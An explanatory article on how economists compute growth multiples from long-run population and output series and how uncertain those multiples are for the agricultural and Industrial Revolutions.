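# Growth multiples of past economic revolutions and their use in projecting future growth

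## What a growth multiple is and what data it is computed from

A growth multiple is the factor by which an economy's growth rate rose from one era to the next. Twelve thousand years ago, world output took millennia to double. By the Middle Ages it took centuries, and since the early nineteenth century it has taken about thirty years. Historians tie the main changes in growth rate to the agricultural revolution, in which people took up farming, and to the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Many economists add the information revolution of computers and networks, though its effect on growth is much harder to see.

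Economists compute such multiples to compare the revolutions and to estimate what another one might do. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson projected from past jumps in growth that the next one could cut the economy's doubling time to weeks. Others have since used the same history to guess at the effect of artificial intelligence. All these projections depend on a few figures about the distant past, some of which are close to guesswork.

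### Rates, doubling times and multiples

Suppose output is Y1 at the start of a period and Y2 at the end. The average growth rate over the period is

g = ln(Y2 / Y1) / years

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the steady rate that would carry output from the first figure to the second, and at a few percent a year it barely differs from the ordinary annual percentage. The doubling time, the number of years output takes to double at that rate, is

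doubling time = ln 2 / g

or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, so that an economy growing 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years. The growth multiple between an old era and a new one is then

multiple = g(new) / g(old)

which equals the old doubling time divided by the new one. Only the first and last years of each era enter the calculation. Whatever happened in between drops out.

A convenient series to practise on comes from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, who compiled it in order to fit a statistical model of accelerating growth. It gives gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In dollars of 1990, GWP is $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. Take 1820 as the break between the old era and the new:

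- Before 1820: ln(741 / 1.6) / 11,819 years = 0.00052, or about 0.05 percent a year, a doubling time of about 1,300 years.
- After 1820: ln(73,640 / 741) / 199 years = 0.0231, or about 2.3 percent a year, a doubling time of 30 years.

The multiple is about 45.

That figure does not directly measure how much bigger the economy became. Output rose about 460-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820 and about 100-fold between 1820 and 2019. It multiplied more in the earlier period, despite slower growth, because that period lasted almost sixty times as long. In this literature, a "hundredfold" change can refer to either the level of output or its growth rate, and the two are easy to confuse.

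The growth multiple also depends on whether it is computed from total output or output per person. GWP is population times output per person, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. In Roodman's figures, population grew 0.047 percent a year before 1820 and 1.0 percent a year afterwards, a multiple of 21. Output per person grew 0.005 percent a year before 1820 and 1.3 percent afterwards, a multiple of about 270. The second multiple is much less reliable because the growth rate before 1820 is very close to zero and depends on an assumption that people in 10,000 BCE lived on $400 a year, compared with $712 in 1820. If the ancient figure were $600, the multiple would be about 900, and if it were $712, there would be no growth before 1820 and the multiple would be undefined.

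The modern growth rate also depends on what is measured. Growth in output per person mixes frontier growth, which occurs in the most productive countries, with catch-up growth, the faster growth of poorer countries as they adopt existing technology. Roodman separates them because only frontier growth can raise world output per person indefinitely. Once a country has caught up, as Japan did, its growth slows. The United States is usually used to measure the frontier, and Roodman puts its growth in output per person at 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Halperin, in *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (2026), puts it at a very steady 2 percent over the last 150 years. For the world as a whole, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2.07 percent a year per person between 1950 and 2024, while total GWP in Roodman's series grew 3.8 percent a year between 1950 and 2019. Population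 growth accounts for most of the difference. So "the modern growth rate" can reasonably mean anything from 1.7 to 3.8 percent, and this choice alone can double a multiple.

### Moving the dates

The exact start of the industrial era is unknown, and estimates depend on the measure. Based on income, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that there were pockets of growth earlier but that the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) uses population instead and places the onset at about 1680 to 1690. The table shows how the multiple changes with the date chosen, using GWP figures from Roodman's series and ending every new era in 2019.

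| Old era | Break | Old rate (% a year) | New rate (% a year) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 10,000 BCE | 1500 | 0.045 | 1.1 | 24 |
| from 10,000 BCE | 1700 | 0.047 | 1.6 | 35 |
| from 10,000 BCE | 1820 | 0.052 | 2.3 | 45 |
| from 10,000 BCE | 1870 | 0.055 | 2.8 | 51 |
| from 10,000 BCE | 1950 | 0.068 | 3.8 | 56 |
| from 5000 BCE | 1820 | 0.087 | 2.3 | 27 |
| from 1 CE | 1820 | 0.12 | 2.3 | 19 |
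| from 1000 CE | 1820 | 0.22 | 2.3 | 10 |
| from 1500 CE | 1820 | 0.31 | 2.3 | 7 |
| from 1700 CE | 1820 | 0.52 | 2.3 | 4 |

A later break between the eras raises the multiple, because it moves slower decades from the short new era, where they lower the average, to the long old era, where they barely affect it. But even across the full range of break dates, including implausible ones, the multiple only a little more than doubles. The start date of the old era matters far more. Growth sped up 45-fold compared with the twelve millennia before 1820 and about fourfold compared with the 120 years before 1820, and both figures are calculated correctly.

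The old era did not have a single growth rate. In this series, GWP grew about 0.005 percent a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE and about 0.5 percent a year between 1700 and 1820, a hundredfold difference within what the worked example treats as one era. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, using an older series, found growth rates spread over five orders of magnitude. Some researchers take this as a reason to drop eras and model growth as rising continuously with the size of the economy. Anyone who keeps the eras has to say when each one starts, because a multiple quoted without its dates is close to meaningless.

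### Why population stands in for output

Population growth accounts for roughly nine-tenths of GWP growth before 1820 in Roodman's series. Economists explain this by describing the world of that time as a Malthusian economy, named after Thomas Malthus, in which extra people absorb any extra output and living standards stay near subsistence. According to Halperin, when wages rose, parents had more children and more of them survived to adulthood, so the population grew until wages fell back to their earlier level. A better plough therefore led, after a few generations, to more villagers living about as poorly as before.

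If preindustrial incomes stayed close to subsistence, population is a fair index of output, and historians can use it to estimate output where they have no economic accounts. The economist J. Bradford De Long argues for this premise in Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*. A preindustrial population with plenty of food roughly doubles each generation, or grows about 2.5 percent a year, as European settlers in the Americas did. Between 5000 BCE and 1345 CE, the world's population grew only 0.07 percent a year, and De Long infers that poverty held it down. Skeletons support this inference. Men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches both today and before farming. De Long openly acknowledges that his method substitutes inference for missing data, writing that "we can make data up out of thin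 air" by reasoning from slow population growth to low incomes.

The inference holds better over millennia than over centuries. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, the survivors are thought to have been better off because land was suddenly plentiful, as the Malthusian mechanism would predict. But in Roodman's series, output per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, because he fills the gaps between known dates by assuming that income moves in the same direction as population. Roodman notes this problem. It hardly affects a multiple that spans twelve thousand years, but it would badly mislead anyone who used the series to study the fourteenth century.

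### Where the long series come from

Almost every long-run figure for world output goes back to Angus Maddison, an economist who spent much of his career estimating the output of as many countries in as many past years as he could. His world totals cover the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913, and more recent years in greater detail. Economists at Groningen continue the work as the Maddison Project. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024), the latest version listed, covers 169 countries up to 2022. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre says it includes income estimates for 13 countries that reach back centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

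For recent decades the method is fairly solid. National accounts give each country's growth, and a survey of prices in a benchmark year lets compilers convert countries' incomes into common units. The choice of benchmark matters for earlier periods, because a country's income in 1800 is calculated by starting from its benchmark income and removing two centuries of estimated growth. In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, Bolt and van Zanden (2025) compare a 1990 benchmark, a 2011 benchmark and a mixture of several, and examine the biases of each. According to the Maddison Project's documentation at Our World in Data, the 2011 prices give the better picture of relative incomes today. The project has also graded its figures by quality. Devec subwiki's *Maddison Project* lists the four grades, from highest to lowest, as official estimates, historical estimates, indirect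 proxies and "guesstimates".

The database primarily provides output per person. *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (Roser, Rohenkohl and colleagues, 2023) multiplies this by population to get total output, so any error in the population estimate carries over into the total.

*Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long 1998) was the first paper to carry an output series back to the Stone Age. De Long took population figures from the economist Michael Kremer and estimated an income to go with each. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with $1,165 more output per person, and he used this relationship to infer incomes before 1820 from population growth. His preferred series also allows for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of modern spending goes on things that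 did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by four. Because he fixes the series to modern prices, this adjustment lowers the early figures, and output per person in 10,000 BCE comes out at $93 instead of $344.

De Long published the series with and without an adjustment for new goods, as well as a version that holds income constant before 1500. With 1800 as the break and 2000 as the end, the growth multiple is about 52 for the preferred series, 39 without the new-goods adjustment and 53 with constant early income. The method of estimating ancient incomes barely changes the multiple here. The new-goods adjustment applies only to the last two centuries, but it raises the multiple substantially because it adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to modern growth.

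Roodman rejects both of De Long's methods. He argues that the link between income and population growth comes from a period when the world was escaping the Malthusian economy, and may be a poor guide to the period before the escape. Maddison later estimated that income fell slightly between the years 1 and 1000, whereas De Long's method gave a rise of more than a fifth. De Long's adjustment for new goods covers only the later period, which exaggerates the contrast, because variety and quality also improved between 800 and 1800. Roodman therefore uses Maddison's incomes from the year 1 onwards and sets income in 10,000 BCE and earlier at $400, Maddison's estimate of subsistence. The first number in the worked example, $1.6 billion, is just 4 million people times $400, as Roodman explains in a plainer account for Open Philanthropy, a funder that employed him.

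The 4 million comes from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Many later estimates draw on this book. Kremer used it, and De Long and then Hanson used it through Kremer, though Hanson replaced the figures before 10,000 BCE. Maddison relied heavily on it for the years before 1500. It is also one of the sources for HYDE, a database of past population and land use. *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution* (2026) starts its reconstruction of early farming populations from HYDE. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, De Long's and Maddison's, which share most of their early population data.

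### How far the early numbers can be trusted

"We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky," McEvedy and Jones wrote of their population estimates. "Well, not often." The economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined their method in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) and concluded that their figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones say there is nothing to base a calculation on for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but still give totals for it. For Burma, they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but give populations back to 400 BCE.

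Guinnane reconstructs how they filled the gaps by working backwards from the first census. When they knew nothing about a country, they often gave it a neighbour's growth rate or a fixed share of a neighbour's population. For example, they gave Afghanistan half as many people as Iran in every year before 1900. They used the same growth figure between the years 1 and 1000 for 35 percent of countries. They also estimated how many people a place could feed from the kind of economy they believed it had, so using those estimates to measure the economy is circular.

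The most troubling habit for growth multiples is judging population estimates by how well they fit an expected growth curve. McEvedy and Jones defended their world population total for the year 1, which was lower than other scholars' figures, partly on the ground that it fitted an exponentially rising curve better. A growth rate computed from that total therefore partly reflects the growth they expected to find.

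Rounding adds further error. The estimates put Portugal's population at 900,000 in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, a rise of 39 percent. Guinnane finds that, allowing for rounding, the true rise could be anywhere from 19 to 58 percent, or about 0.17 to 0.46 percent a year. The highest possible growth rate is thus more than two and a half times the lowest, even if the estimates were perfect before rounding.

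Guinnane mainly criticizes research that treats each country's figure as a separate observation. World totals are less exposed to this criticism because errors for single countries partly cancel when added up, though less than they would if growth rates had not been copied from one country to the next. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but De Long remarks that their closeness does not mean they are correct, "just that they are the same". Later authors copied and adjusted earlier estimates, as Roodman notes, and McEvedy and Jones themselves paid attention to the existing consensus.

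HYDE's population figures have an estimated uncertainty of plus or minus 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Errors of that size change the multiple in the worked example surprisingly little. Halving the starting figure of $1.6 billion lowers the multiple from 45 to 40, and doubling it raises the multiple to 50. The effect is small because the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the starting figure and is averaged over nearly twelve thousand years.

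Growth rates for shorter and earlier periods are more sensitive to errors in the population estimates. Between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, while farming was taking hold, the standard series shows population rising from 4 million to 5 million, a change much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Kenneth Blaxter estimated the population around 5000 BCE at about eight times the standard figure. Using his estimate makes the calculated growth rate over those five thousand years about ten times as high.

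## The agricultural revolution: a multiple of 250, or of two

The best-known growth multiple for the agricultural revolution is about 250. Hanson gives the arithmetic in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. Some two million years ago there were about 10,000 protohumans. When farming began, about 10,000 years ago, there were about 4 million modern humans. The farming population then doubled about every 900 years.

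- Before farming: ln(4,000,000 / 10,000) / 2,000,000 years = 0.000003, or 0.0003 percent a year, a doubling time of about 230,000 years.
- After farming: ln 2 / 900 years = 0.00077, or 0.077 percent a year.

The multiple is 257, which Hanson rounds to 250. The 900-year doubling time comes from a curve he fitted to De Long's output series, and it roughly matches De Long's rate for preindustrial population growth.

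The figure of 10,000 protohumans is much less certain. Hanson took it from John Hawks and colleagues, who inferred it from genetic evidence and could not rule out steady exponential growth from then until farming. His only estimate between those two points is half a million people, which he dates to 750,000 BCE. It implies doubling times of about 220,000 years before that date and 250,000 years after it, which is consistent with steady growth. But three figures are very few for two million years, and other genetic work suggests that growth was less steady. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* cites a genome study by Li and Durbin in which the human population peaked between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago, fell, and began to rise again 50,000 to 30,000 years ago.

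The same article cites an estimate by Cohen that population grew 0.001 to 0.003 percent a year during the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. By that estimate, a farming population that doubled every 900 years grew 26 to 77 times as fast as the population before it. Errors in the estimated number of protohumans matter less. If there had been 20,000 of them, Hanson's multiple would be about 290.

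All these figures measure population growth, and nobody has shown that farming raised living standards. In many regions the first farmers were smaller and sicker than foragers, as the economist Samuel Bowles wrote in New Scientist (2011). The growth was too slow for anyone to notice. At 0.077 percent a year, a village of 100 people gains two people in 25 years, compared with one person in about 3,300 years at the earlier rate.

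### From dated sites to a growth rate

Archaeologists can estimate prehistoric population growth without guessing total populations. Plants and animals stop taking in carbon when they die, and the radioactive carbon-14 in their remains decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can date charcoal, bone or nutshells from an old campsite. In 1987, John Rick proposed using the number of such dates to track population change. *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP (3550–1550 BCE) in selected study regions of Central Europe* gives his assumption as "more people = more sites = more" radiocarbon dates.

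Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied the method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. They first calibrated each date, converting the laboratory measurement into a range of possible calendar years with a probability for each. They then added up the probabilities for each year to get a curve, the summed probability distribution, whose height serves as an index of population. Because older material has had longer to rot or wash away, they divided the curve by an estimate of how much survives from each period. They plotted the result on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth appears as a straight line, and measured the slope.

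Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population of Wyoming and Colorado lived by foraging and grew by an estimated 0.041 ± 0.003 percent a year. Radiocarbon studies of Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm, found about the same rate, as did a study of Australia. Zahid and colleagues concluded that the long-term growth rate did not rise with the introduction of farming, and that something common to the whole species, such as global climate or human biology, must have set it.

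At 0.041 percent a year, a population doubles in about 1,700 years. Dividing that by Hanson's 900 years for farmers gives a multiple of 1.9 for the agricultural revolution. If early European farmers represent the farming era instead, the multiple is about one.

The method has well-known weaknesses. *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* recounts three kinds of bias that Rick himself listed: people in some periods left more datable material than in others, some of it survived better, and archaeologists have looked harder for some of it. A well-funded team may take dozens of dates from one site while a rescue dig takes one or two from another just as large. Researchers usually correct for this by pooling dates from the same site that are close together, but according to *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term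 human activity*, this correction treats all sites as equal in size. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models of radiocarbon dates* raises the more basic problem that researchers are vague about what event each date represents, and therefore about what they are counting.

A constant bias doesn't affect the growth rate, which depends only on relative change. Even the correction for lost material makes little difference here. Without it, Zahid and colleagues get 0.053 percent instead of 0.041. Biases that change along with the way of life are a bigger problem. If farmers gathered in larger settlements than foragers did, counting every site equally would understate the farmers' growth and push the multiple down towards one. One reader commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel's essay on premodern growth, doubts that radiocarbon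 can track growth at all while people are changing how they live and what they make, as they were during the agricultural revolution.

As a check, Zahid and colleagues also fitted a growth rate to HYDE's world population totals and got 0.043 percent a year between 12,000 and 2,000 years ago. HYDE's totals for such early dates are very uncertain, so the agreement provides only limited support.

The radiocarbon rate also conflicts with the standard population series. Four million people growing 0.041 percent a year from 10,000 BCE would have become about 30 million by 5000 BCE. The standard series has 5 million at that date, while Kenneth Blaxter's estimate is about 40 million. If the radiocarbon rate held worldwide, Blaxter's estimate is closer, and the population was already growing at roughly the farming-era rate when most people still foraged.

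### Why a growth spell is not a long-run average

Forager populations cannot always have grown by 0.04 percent a year. Over two million years, that rate would multiply a population by a number more than 300 digits long. Zahid and colleagues project the rate backwards from the billion people alive in 1800 and get a handful of individuals about 50,000 years ago. They regard this as consistent with a small African population before then. But humans had already existed for at least 150,000 years, so for most of that time their numbers must have grown far more slowly or repeatedly fallen.

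The measured rate therefore comes from a favorable period for growth. The period began as the ice age was ending, on a continent that people had reached only a few thousand years earlier. Zahid and colleagues also chose the years in which their curve clearly rises. Between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago, the curve levels off and then declines, perhaps because people moved away, though a curve for all of North America shows no such decline.

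Twentieth-century hunter-gatherer populations grew much faster still, averaging 1.1 percent a year, as Gurven and Davison (2019) report in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*. A group of 100 people growing 1 percent a year would outnumber today's world population in less than two thousand years. Anthropologists call the mismatch between such rates and slow prehistoric growth the forager population paradox.

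Gurven and Davison used birth and death rates from ten small-scale societies to work out what would have reduced their growth to zero. Ordinary year-to-year variation was far too small to do so. Lower fertility or higher mortality alone would have been enough only at levels that almost no known society has had. Catastrophes alone could also have stopped growth, but for the average hunter-gatherer population, a disaster that multiplied child deaths by five and adult deaths by twenty would have to strike every 21 years. In the combination they find most plausible, women have five births each, mortality is 20 percent higher than observed, and one such disaster strikes every 120 years. However, living memory and records covering about a century show no disasters on the required scale among the fast-growing Hadza, Ache and Tsimane. Gurven and Davison suggest that anthropologists have mostly studied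 populations recovering from earlier crashes.

Radiocarbon dates would miss such swings. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, simulated a foraging population that rose and crashed every 50 to 100 years, growing by up to 3 percent a year in the upswings. They drew 5,000 artificial radiocarbon dates from it and built a curve in the usual way. The curve showed no crashes, only a gentle rise of 0.1 percent a year, close to the 0.07 percent annual growth they had set for the land's productivity. Real foragers seem to have lived through similar cycles. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Finland, who then lived by hunting and gathering, show rapid population growth before a severe crash between 1645 and 1655, when communities complained of scarce game and hunger.

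Tallavaara and Jørgensen conclude that a radiocarbon growth rate measures change in the number of people the land can support, and that forager populations cannot keep growing unless the land becomes more productive. Short population crashes cannot explain the gap between 0.04 and 0.0003 percent, because the radiocarbon rate already averages over them. Something longer must have held numbers down before the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago. Zahid and colleagues suspect a decline during the coldest part of the last ice age. If the land was becoming more productive for everyone in the early Holocene, forager and farmer populations could have grown at similar rates for several thousand years, even if only farmers could keep raising the number of people it could support after the climate settled.

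The table compares farmers who double every 900 years with each estimate of forager growth.

| Forager growth | Rate (% a year) | Doubling time (years) | Farming multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two million years before farming (Hanson) | 0.0003 | 230,000 | 257 |
| Pleistocene (Cohen) | 0.001–0.003 | 23,000–69,000 | 26–77 |
| Wyoming and Colorado, 13,000–6,000 years ago (Zahid and colleagues) | 0.041 | 1,700 | 1.9 |
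| Twentieth-century hunter-gatherers (Gurven and Davison) | 1.1 | 63 | 0.07 |

The bottom row is absurd as a history of the world, since it would mean that farming slowed growth to less than a tenth of its former rate. The error comes from using a short spell of growth in place of a long average. The Wyoming figure has the same fault in a milder form. Hanson's figure avoids it, but averages over ice ages, near-extinctions and several kinds of human, none of which has much to do with how people got their food. A multiple of 250 is defensible as a comparison of population growth rates before and after farming began, but it is a poor estimate of farming's effect on growth because it also includes the effect of the end of the ice age.

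Recent work mostly supports a slow start. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* accepts that early farming and foraging populations grew at similar rates until fairly deep into the Holocene, and finds farming's explosive potential hard to detect before the mid-Holocene. Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth with an application to Central West Argentina*, report that long periods of roughly exponential growth occurred on nearly every continent, whether people farmed or not. In their model, a population grows until food per person runs short, which prompts people to adopt a new way of producing food and allows another burst of growth. Centuries of expansion are then a series of such bursts, and the adoption of farming may have set off one of several.

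### More births and more deaths

Skeletons provide stronger evidence that farming had an effect. When women have more children, a larger share of the people buried in a cemetery died young, because there are more children to die. The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel compared data from 200 cemeteries and found that births rose abruptly as farming arrived. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, he estimated that births in the Levant, the eastern shore of the Mediterranean, rose from 4.5 to 10 per woman. Archaeologists call this rise in births and the accompanying population growth the Neolithic demographic transition.

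Settled life is the usual explanation. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* points to stored crops, which could feed more people, and to starchy foods suitable for weaning infants. Mothers who wean earlier can conceive again sooner, and those who don't have to carry small children from camp to camp have less reason to space their births.

Cemeteries cannot show how much deaths also rose, and the growth rate depends on the difference between births and deaths. Zahid and colleagues calculate that, with the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, a population grows 0.04 percent a year if women average 4.11 births. At 4.15 births it grows twice as fast. By the same arithmetic, Hanson's entire 250-fold acceleration requires less than one extra birth for every ten women. A rise from 4.5 births to 10, with no change in mortality, would have added about 3 percentage points to annual growth,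 enough to double a population in less than 25 years. No such growth lasted for long, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births. One likely reason, which Bowles mentions, is that farmers lived close to one another and to their animals.

The surge was also temporary. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* infers from the share of young skeletons that population was stationary before farming, grew for about 720 years after farming arrived, and then stayed relatively stable for nearly a thousand years. So in any one region, farming seems to have raised population more than it raised the permanent growth rate. World population could still have grown fairly steadily for thousands of years, because the surge reached regions at different times and farmers kept improving their crops and methods. Hanson's 900-year doubling time may be an average over many local periods of growth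 and stability.

### What started people farming

Climate is an obvious possible explanation for farming, since humans had foraged for well over a hundred thousand years and then took up farming in several places within a few thousand. According to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, the ice-age climate changed too quickly for farming, then became steadier, warmer and wetter. Carbon dioxide also mattered, because during the coldest periods its concentration was only 180 to 200 parts per million, which *Uncooling the planet* describes as near the lower limit for wild cereals. Yields were poor and unreliable until it rose to about 270. This accounts well for the timing, but a better climate also improved the supply of wild food and so helped foragers.

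Farming also required suitable plants, but their presence alone does not explain much. People at Jeftelik in western Syria were harvesting wild cereals about 14,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed them. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* describes cutting cereals with sickles as a minor part of their varied plant gathering. It is also unclear whether the cereals people chose were the most productive grasses available. *Cereal progenitors differ in stand harvest characteristics from related wild grasses* (Preece, Clamp and colleagues, 2017) notes that in earlier experiments the wild ancestors of crops did not consistently yield more than related grasses when each plant grew without competition.

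Another theory holds that population growth drove people to farm. Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates to reconstruct North American population, according to Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016). The population in the east of the continent nearly doubled around 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago, and people domesticated plants there about 5,000 years ago. This evidence has all the weaknesses of radiocarbon counts. But *An earlier revolution* cites several genetic studies that also date the growth of farming peoples to long before they farmed, though it warns that such dating is difficult. If population growth came first, some of the acceleration measured by a multiple helped cause farming rather than resulting from it.

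In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, the economist Andrea Matranga (2024) argues that farming began because the climate became more seasonal. In his account, hunter-gatherers stored food from months of plenty for months of scarcity, and settled beside their stores because they were hard to carry. Once settled, they found it much easier to start planting. Using global climate data and the dates at which farming appeared, he finds that people in more seasonal places were more likely to invent farming and quicker to copy it from neighbours. If people settled before they farmed, higher fertility could have begun before the first harvest.

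Evidence on labor productivity counts against the simpler explanation that farming was a better way to get food. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, estimated how many calories people obtain from an hour of work, using archaeological evidence and records of foragers and of farmers who had hand tools and plenty of land. He found foragers about 50 percent more productive, according to a summary from the Santa Fe Institute (2011), where he works. The comparison relies heavily on recent peoples, whose land and skills may differ from those of the first farmers, but the gap is wide.

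If Bowles is right, the agricultural revolution did not begin with a rise in output per hour of work, so it does not fit the familiar account of growth in which a better technique makes workers more productive and the economy expands as a result. Farming could still have raised total output, because it allowed more people to live on the same land, each working for a smaller return. Bowles credits farming's early success to social, military and demographic advantages. It could spread without leaving people better fed if farmers had more surviving children than their neighbours or could drive those neighbours out.

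In *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025) modelled this competition in three regions and fitted the model to radiocarbon dates. In eastern Iberia, incoming farmers outnumbered foragers after about 175 years, and the foragers were gone after about 340. In Denmark the same changes took about 460 and 735 years, and in more than half of the simulations that fitted the data, foragers were still there at the end of the study period. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, the farming population grew more slowly, and a decline among the foragers drove the replacement at first. The model's growth rates for farmers include migrants, so they don't measure births minus deaths, but they show how farming could take over a region within a few centuries while world population was barely growing.

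### Dating a revolution that happened many times

People invented farming independently in several parts of the world. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* lists seven: the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa, northern China, southern China, the Andes, Mexico and North America. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* counts a dozen. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation in relation to emerging cereal cultivation* reports that many archaeologists see a patchwork of local changes even within the Fertile Crescent, with people cultivating wild cereals well before the plants show signs of domestication. After that, it often took millennia for people to depend more on crops than on wild food.

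Farming then spread unevenly. It reached eastern Iberia around 5600 BCE and Denmark around 4000 BCE, after its northern frontier had stalled for more than a thousand years. It did not reach Kyushu until around 1000 BCE. A world population total for any year in between includes established farmers, new farmers whose numbers were surging, and foragers.

Computing a multiple still requires choosing one start date for the farming era. In Hanson's fitted curve, farming overtakes hunting as the larger part of the world economy around 4900 BCE, some five thousand years after the first farmers. Starting the era there leaves out the slow early millennia and gives a multiple of about 250. In the standard series, population grows 0.047 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1820, and starting the era at 10,000 BCE lowers the multiple to about 160.

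## The Industrial Revolution: how much growth sped up

Arithmetic is enough to show that growth sped up with industry. Jason Crawford, writing for Roots of Progress, quotes a thought experiment by the economist Paul Romer, who starts from an income of $40,000 per person in 2000 and works backwards at 2 percent growth a year. Income in the year 1000 would have been a hundredth of a cent, far too little to live on. In the 1770s it would have been about $500, which is close to subsistence, so growth at the modern rate cannot have started long before then.

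The size of the acceleration is much less certain. The growth multiple ranges from 2.5 to 60, depending on the place, the dates and what is measured.

### World output and British output per person

The figure of 60 comes from Hanson. In IEEE Spectrum, he puts the doubling time of world output during the farming era, which covers most of the past 7,000 years, at 900 years, or growth of 0.077 percent a year. Within the last few centuries, output began doubling faster and faster, approaching a new doubling time of about 15 years, or growth of 4.6 percent a year.

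Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, calculates a growth multiple of about 15 from output per person in the United Kingdom. Output per person grew about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652 and 1.02 percent a year between 1850 and 1913, so its doubling time fell from about 1,000 years to 68. Clancy leaves out the two centuries in between, when growth was accelerating.

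The two old rates are almost the same, but only by coincidence. Hanson's is mostly population growth across all the world's farming societies, and Clancy's is growth in income per person in one country. The fourfold gap between the multiples therefore comes from the modern rates, which differ by about 3.6 percentage points. That difference breaks down roughly as follows:

- **0.8 points:** World output has grown 3.8 percent a year since 1950 in Roodman's series, not 4.6. Hanson's figure is the rate his fitted curve is approaching, and De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, worth about 0.7 points a year, probably explains most of the rest.
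- **1.6 points:** World population rose from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to 7.7 billion in 2019. Clancy's measure excludes population growth.
- **0.2 points:** Poorer countries have, on balance, caught up slightly with the richest since 1950.
- **1.0 point:** Output per person in the United States has grown about 2 percent a year since 1950, twice as fast as in Britain before 1913.

### How much of world growth is new technology

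The table applies the same split to the whole period since 1820. The United States represents the frontier, with growth of 2 percent a year after 1950 and 1.7 percent over the whole period. The last column shows world growth minus both population growth and frontier growth.

| Period | World output (% a year) | Population | Frontier growth | Net catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1950 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
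| 1950–2019 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | +0.2 |
| 1820–2019 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.4 |

Before 1950, catch-up was negative because the United States and a few other countries pulled away while most of the world grew slowly or not at all. After 1950, the gap stopped widening and began to close a little. World growth was 2.3 percentage points faster in the later period, but only about 0.5 points of that came from faster frontier growth. Faster population growth and the end of the divergence contributed about 0.9 points each.

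These figures probably understate how much growth at the frontier sped up. Britain was richer than the United States in 1820, so some American growth in the nineteenth century was catch-up. British output per person grew only about 1 percent a year before the First World War. Frontier growth has doubled compared with that rate.

Catch-up after 1950 was very large in some countries, though it looks small for the world as a whole. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) compares output per hour worked in Britain, France and West Germany. West German output per hour grew 5.8 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, rising from 70 to 112 percent of the British level. French output per hour rose from 80 to 113 percent of the British level. Britain fell behind even though its own output per hour was growing faster than ever before, at 3.7 percent a year.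 The world average doesn't show such cases, partly because other countries, such as Argentina, lost ground. Population also grew faster in poor countries than in rich ones, which pulls average income down even when every country is getting richer.

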